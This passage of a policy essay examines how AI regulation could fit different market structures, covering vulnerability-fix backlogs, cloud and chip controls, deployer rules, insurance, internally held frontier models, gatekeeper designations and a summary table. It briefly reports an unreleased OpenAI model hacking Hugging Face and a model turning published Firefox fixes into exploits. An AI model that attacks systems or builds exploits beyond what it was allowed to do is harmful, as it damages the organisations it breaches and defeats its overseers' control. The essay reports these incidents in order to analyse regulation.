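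Repairs seem to have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November. Anthropic had marked 217 of them, about 0.6 percent, as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Some reports were wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

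The ledger doesn't show everything the delay achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without announcing it, so the true number of repairs may be much higher. Open-source software, at least, seems to be short of people to check and repair flaws rather than models to find them.

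A fix can even help attackers if users don't install it quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study that gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but users had not yet received. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

A six-month delay is less useful against some other dangers. Scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first widely used vaccines that December. If a model could help design a new virus, six months wouldn't be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. It might be enough to get more DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

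Refusing a license doesn't necessarily lengthen the followers' lag. Followers who learn by studying the leader's outputs can't start until the leader releases its model, but those who make the same discoveries independently keep advancing during the review, so a 90-day review uses up half of a six-month lead. Regulators should therefore give defenders access while the review is under way.

### Control through cloud providers and chips

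Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs hardware to run it. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up 1.1 terabytes of memory. That requires at least six chips with 192 gigabytes each, which most people would rent.

A government could require cloud providers to check customers' identities and cut off those who misuse a model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large AI training runs. Three companies dominate the cloud market, so regulators would have few large providers to supervise.

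Policymakers could also regulate companies that run open-weight models for other businesses. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A host sees its customers' requests, so it can monitor them and ban users, which the publisher of the weights can't do.

These controls would catch large operations more easily than small ones. AISI spent about $85 running a long simulated attack on a corporate network with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and estimated that the attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. No cloud company could distinguish a $46 attack from ordinary use by the amount of computing alone, but a provider could notice the $4.6 million a criminal would spend attacking 100,000 companies at that price.

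The controls would also weaken with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. If open-weight models catch up after six months, cloud rules may provide only about six more months of protection before an attacker can run an equally capable model at home.

Cloud and chip companies may also need regulation for economic reasons. Suppose each developer in Goldstein and Salib's four-developer scenario spends $5 trillion a year on chips and cloud services, and the suppliers have enough market power to keep 40 percent of that as profit. The suppliers would make $8 trillion a year in profit, 20 times the four developers' combined profit. Neutrality rules for chips and clouds, like those Narechania and Sitaraman proposed, would then be more useful than rules for models.

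AMD, Intel and Google are all trying to take business from Nvidia, so Goldstein and Salib don't predict that chips and cloud computing will stay concentrated. If Nvidia's rivals succeed, chip buyers will benefit, but governments will have more suppliers to supervise.

### Deployers, insurers and public defenses

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their plan for regulating developers partly assumed training would stay expensive. They wrote that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating how people use them and protecting against dangerous uses.

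Rules for specific uses work regardless of who trained the model. A bank has to obey lending law whether it rents a model from OpenAI or runs one it downloaded. The bank also has an address, a license and records that an inspector can examine, while the publisher of the model may be anonymous or abroad. These rules are much less effective against criminals, who don't apply for permission or keep honest records.

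Incident reporting would remain useful, but hospitals, banks and hosting companies would have to file the reports. The developer of a closed model can see what its customers do with it, but only the user or host can see what happens with a downloaded one. Each report would have to name the exact version of the model, so that if 20 hospitals reported the same dosing error, a regulator could warn every other hospital that used that version.

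Victims could still sue, but they would often have to sue the business that used the model. A small developer might have only $5 million to cover $500 million in damage, and thin profits would leave even large developers with less money to pay claims. Legislators could require businesses that use AI for risky work to carry insurance.

Insurers would then have a reason to reward safety. If an untested model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a hospital a $20 million loss, the expected annual loss is $20,000. If testing reduces the chance to one in 5,000, the expected loss falls to $4,000. The insurer could charge up to $16,000 less a year to cover the tested model, which would give the hospital a reason to choose it over an otherwise identical one.

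Insurance works badly when many customers have the same accident at once. If 5,000 hospitals used the same model and one fault cost each of them $20 million, the claims would total $100 billion. Interchangeable models let hospitals spread this risk by using different ones, unless most of the alternatives are copies of the same open-weight model. For nuclear accidents, American law makes reactor owners buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damage exceeds their coverage. A similar fund could cover large AI accidents, although a pandemic caused by AI could still exhaust it.

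Governments would have to rely more on defenses that work against deliberate attacks whichever model the attacker uses, such as software repairs and screening of DNA orders. Open-weight models can help with this. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an unreleased OpenAI model hacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. If he is right, making models available to defenders isn't enough, and public money should go first to hospitals and other organizations that are slow to update their systems.

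### When the strongest models stay inside companies

Public models could become interchangeable while a few companies keep much stronger ones for themselves. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than those they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some insiders expect to solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

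Market data could mislead a regulator if models became interchangeable. The industry would look competitive because prices would be close to running costs and open-weight models would be only a few months behind. But Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An Anthropic mathematician used a private model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody outside the company could buy an equivalent.

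If the leading developers kept their best models private, the public ones would also become interchangeable sooner, because open-weight developers could catch up with the public frontier in about four months. If competition then cut OpenAI's margin over running costs from $12.5 billion a year to $1.25 billion, a year's margin would cover less than a third of a $3.9 billion training run. The company would need another source of income, and it could use its internal model to design drugs, write software or trade securities. It would then have market power in those industries, where its competitors would have no comparable tool.

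Antitrust authorities could force the company to sell access to its internal model, but that might put a dangerous model on the market. Restricted access is a possible compromise. Mills describes one version, in which companies keep their frontier models in-house but sell products based on them for science, mathematics and business. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic already gives vetted cybersecurity teams access to models with reduced safeguards.

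Restricted access would make neutrality important again. A security company that got access would have a large advantage over one that didn't, so developers should have to publish their criteria and apply them equally, including to companies they own or invest in.

A release license has no effect on a model that its developer never releases. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, and the unreleased OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face is an example. Regulators would have to rely on security requirements, inspectors inside the company and approval before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would require. Security would matter even more than it does now, because anyone who stole the model's weights would have it at once, while followers might take longer to match a model whose outputs they had never seen.

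### Laws that can fit more than one market

Legislators don't know which of these markets they will face, so they could write rules that begin and end as conditions change. The EU's Digital Markets Act already places special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that run an important digital service and have an entrenched position. The law generally presumes a position is entrenched if the service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. The European Commission must review each gatekeeper's designation at least every three years. The law covers cloud computing and virtual assistants, but it doesn't list AI models as a separate service.

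Britain relies more on judgment than on fixed numbers. Its Competition and Markets Authority can designate a large company that has "substantial and entrenched" market power in a digital activity, and then write rules for that company. The investigation normally takes up to nine months, and the designation lasts five years. In October 2025 the authority designated Google for its search business, but initially left out Google's Gemini assistant.

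Both systems would probably leave AI developers alone in a fully competitive market, as they should. They might respond too slowly if automated research let one developer pull far ahead. A five-year designation is also long for this industry. If the cost of matching a given model keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 180 in that time.

A version for AI could use shorter periods and more direct measures of market power. For example, a regulator might designate a developer that receives more than half of business spending on model APIs and has had no close rival for a year. The designation could last 18 months and end early if the developer's share stayed below 40 percent for six months. The gap between the two thresholds would prevent small changes in market share from repeatedly switching the rules on and off. Anthropic had the largest share in the 2025 estimates,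 at 40 percent, so the rules would not have applied to any developer.

American telephone law shows how to lift rules when competition arrives. In 1995, 11 years after the break-up of AT&T, the Federal Communications Commission decided that the company no longer dominated domestic long-distance service and freed it from price caps there. Congress went further in 1996 and told the commission to stop applying a rule to telecommunications companies once the rule was no longer needed to keep prices fair or protect consumers, as long as lifting it served the public interest. A company can ask for this relief, which is granted automatically if the commission doesn't refuse within a year, or 15 months with an extension.

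An AI law should limit this kind of relief to economic rules, because competition can't replace safety duties. Expiry dates should also apply only to economic rules. Neutrality rules, for example, could end after three years unless Congress renewed them. Safety duties could continue until Congress repealed them, so that deadlock wouldn't cause a necessary one to lapse. But Congress can keep extending a temporary program. In 2002 it created one to share insurers' losses from terrorism until the end of 2005, and in 2019 it extended that program for the fourth time.

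A threshold based on research spending can cover a company that keeps its best model private, which a threshold based on sales might miss. But a fixed amount such as $1 billion works badly if frontier models become cheap to develop. If the largest research budget fell to $800 million, no developer would be covered, although the models might be just as dangerous. The law could instead cover every developer that spends at least a tenth as much as the top spender. The threshold would be $900 million if the top spender spent $9 billion, and $80 million if it spent $800 million. Like any spending threshold, it could still miss developers that catch up while spending little.

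The table matches five market conditions to the rules that suit them.

| Market | Economic rules | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| One developer with a lasting lead | Neutrality; separation if neutrality fails; price control as a last resort | Release license; resident inspectors; a tested fallback for critical users |
| A few leaders, with followers months behind | Antitrust; neutrality with an expiry date | Release license; early access for defenders; public money for repairs |
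| Interchangeable models, but concentrated chips and cloud computing | Antitrust for models; neutrality for chips and cloud computing | Identity checks and monitoring by cloud providers and hosts; use rules; incident reports from users |
| Interchangeable public models, with stronger ones inside a few companies | Published criteria for restricted access; antitrust scrutiny in industries where developers use their internal models | Security requirements; resident inspectors; approval before internal use |
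| Cheap training and many suppliers at every layer | Antitrust | Use rules; liability with compulsory insurance; public defenses |
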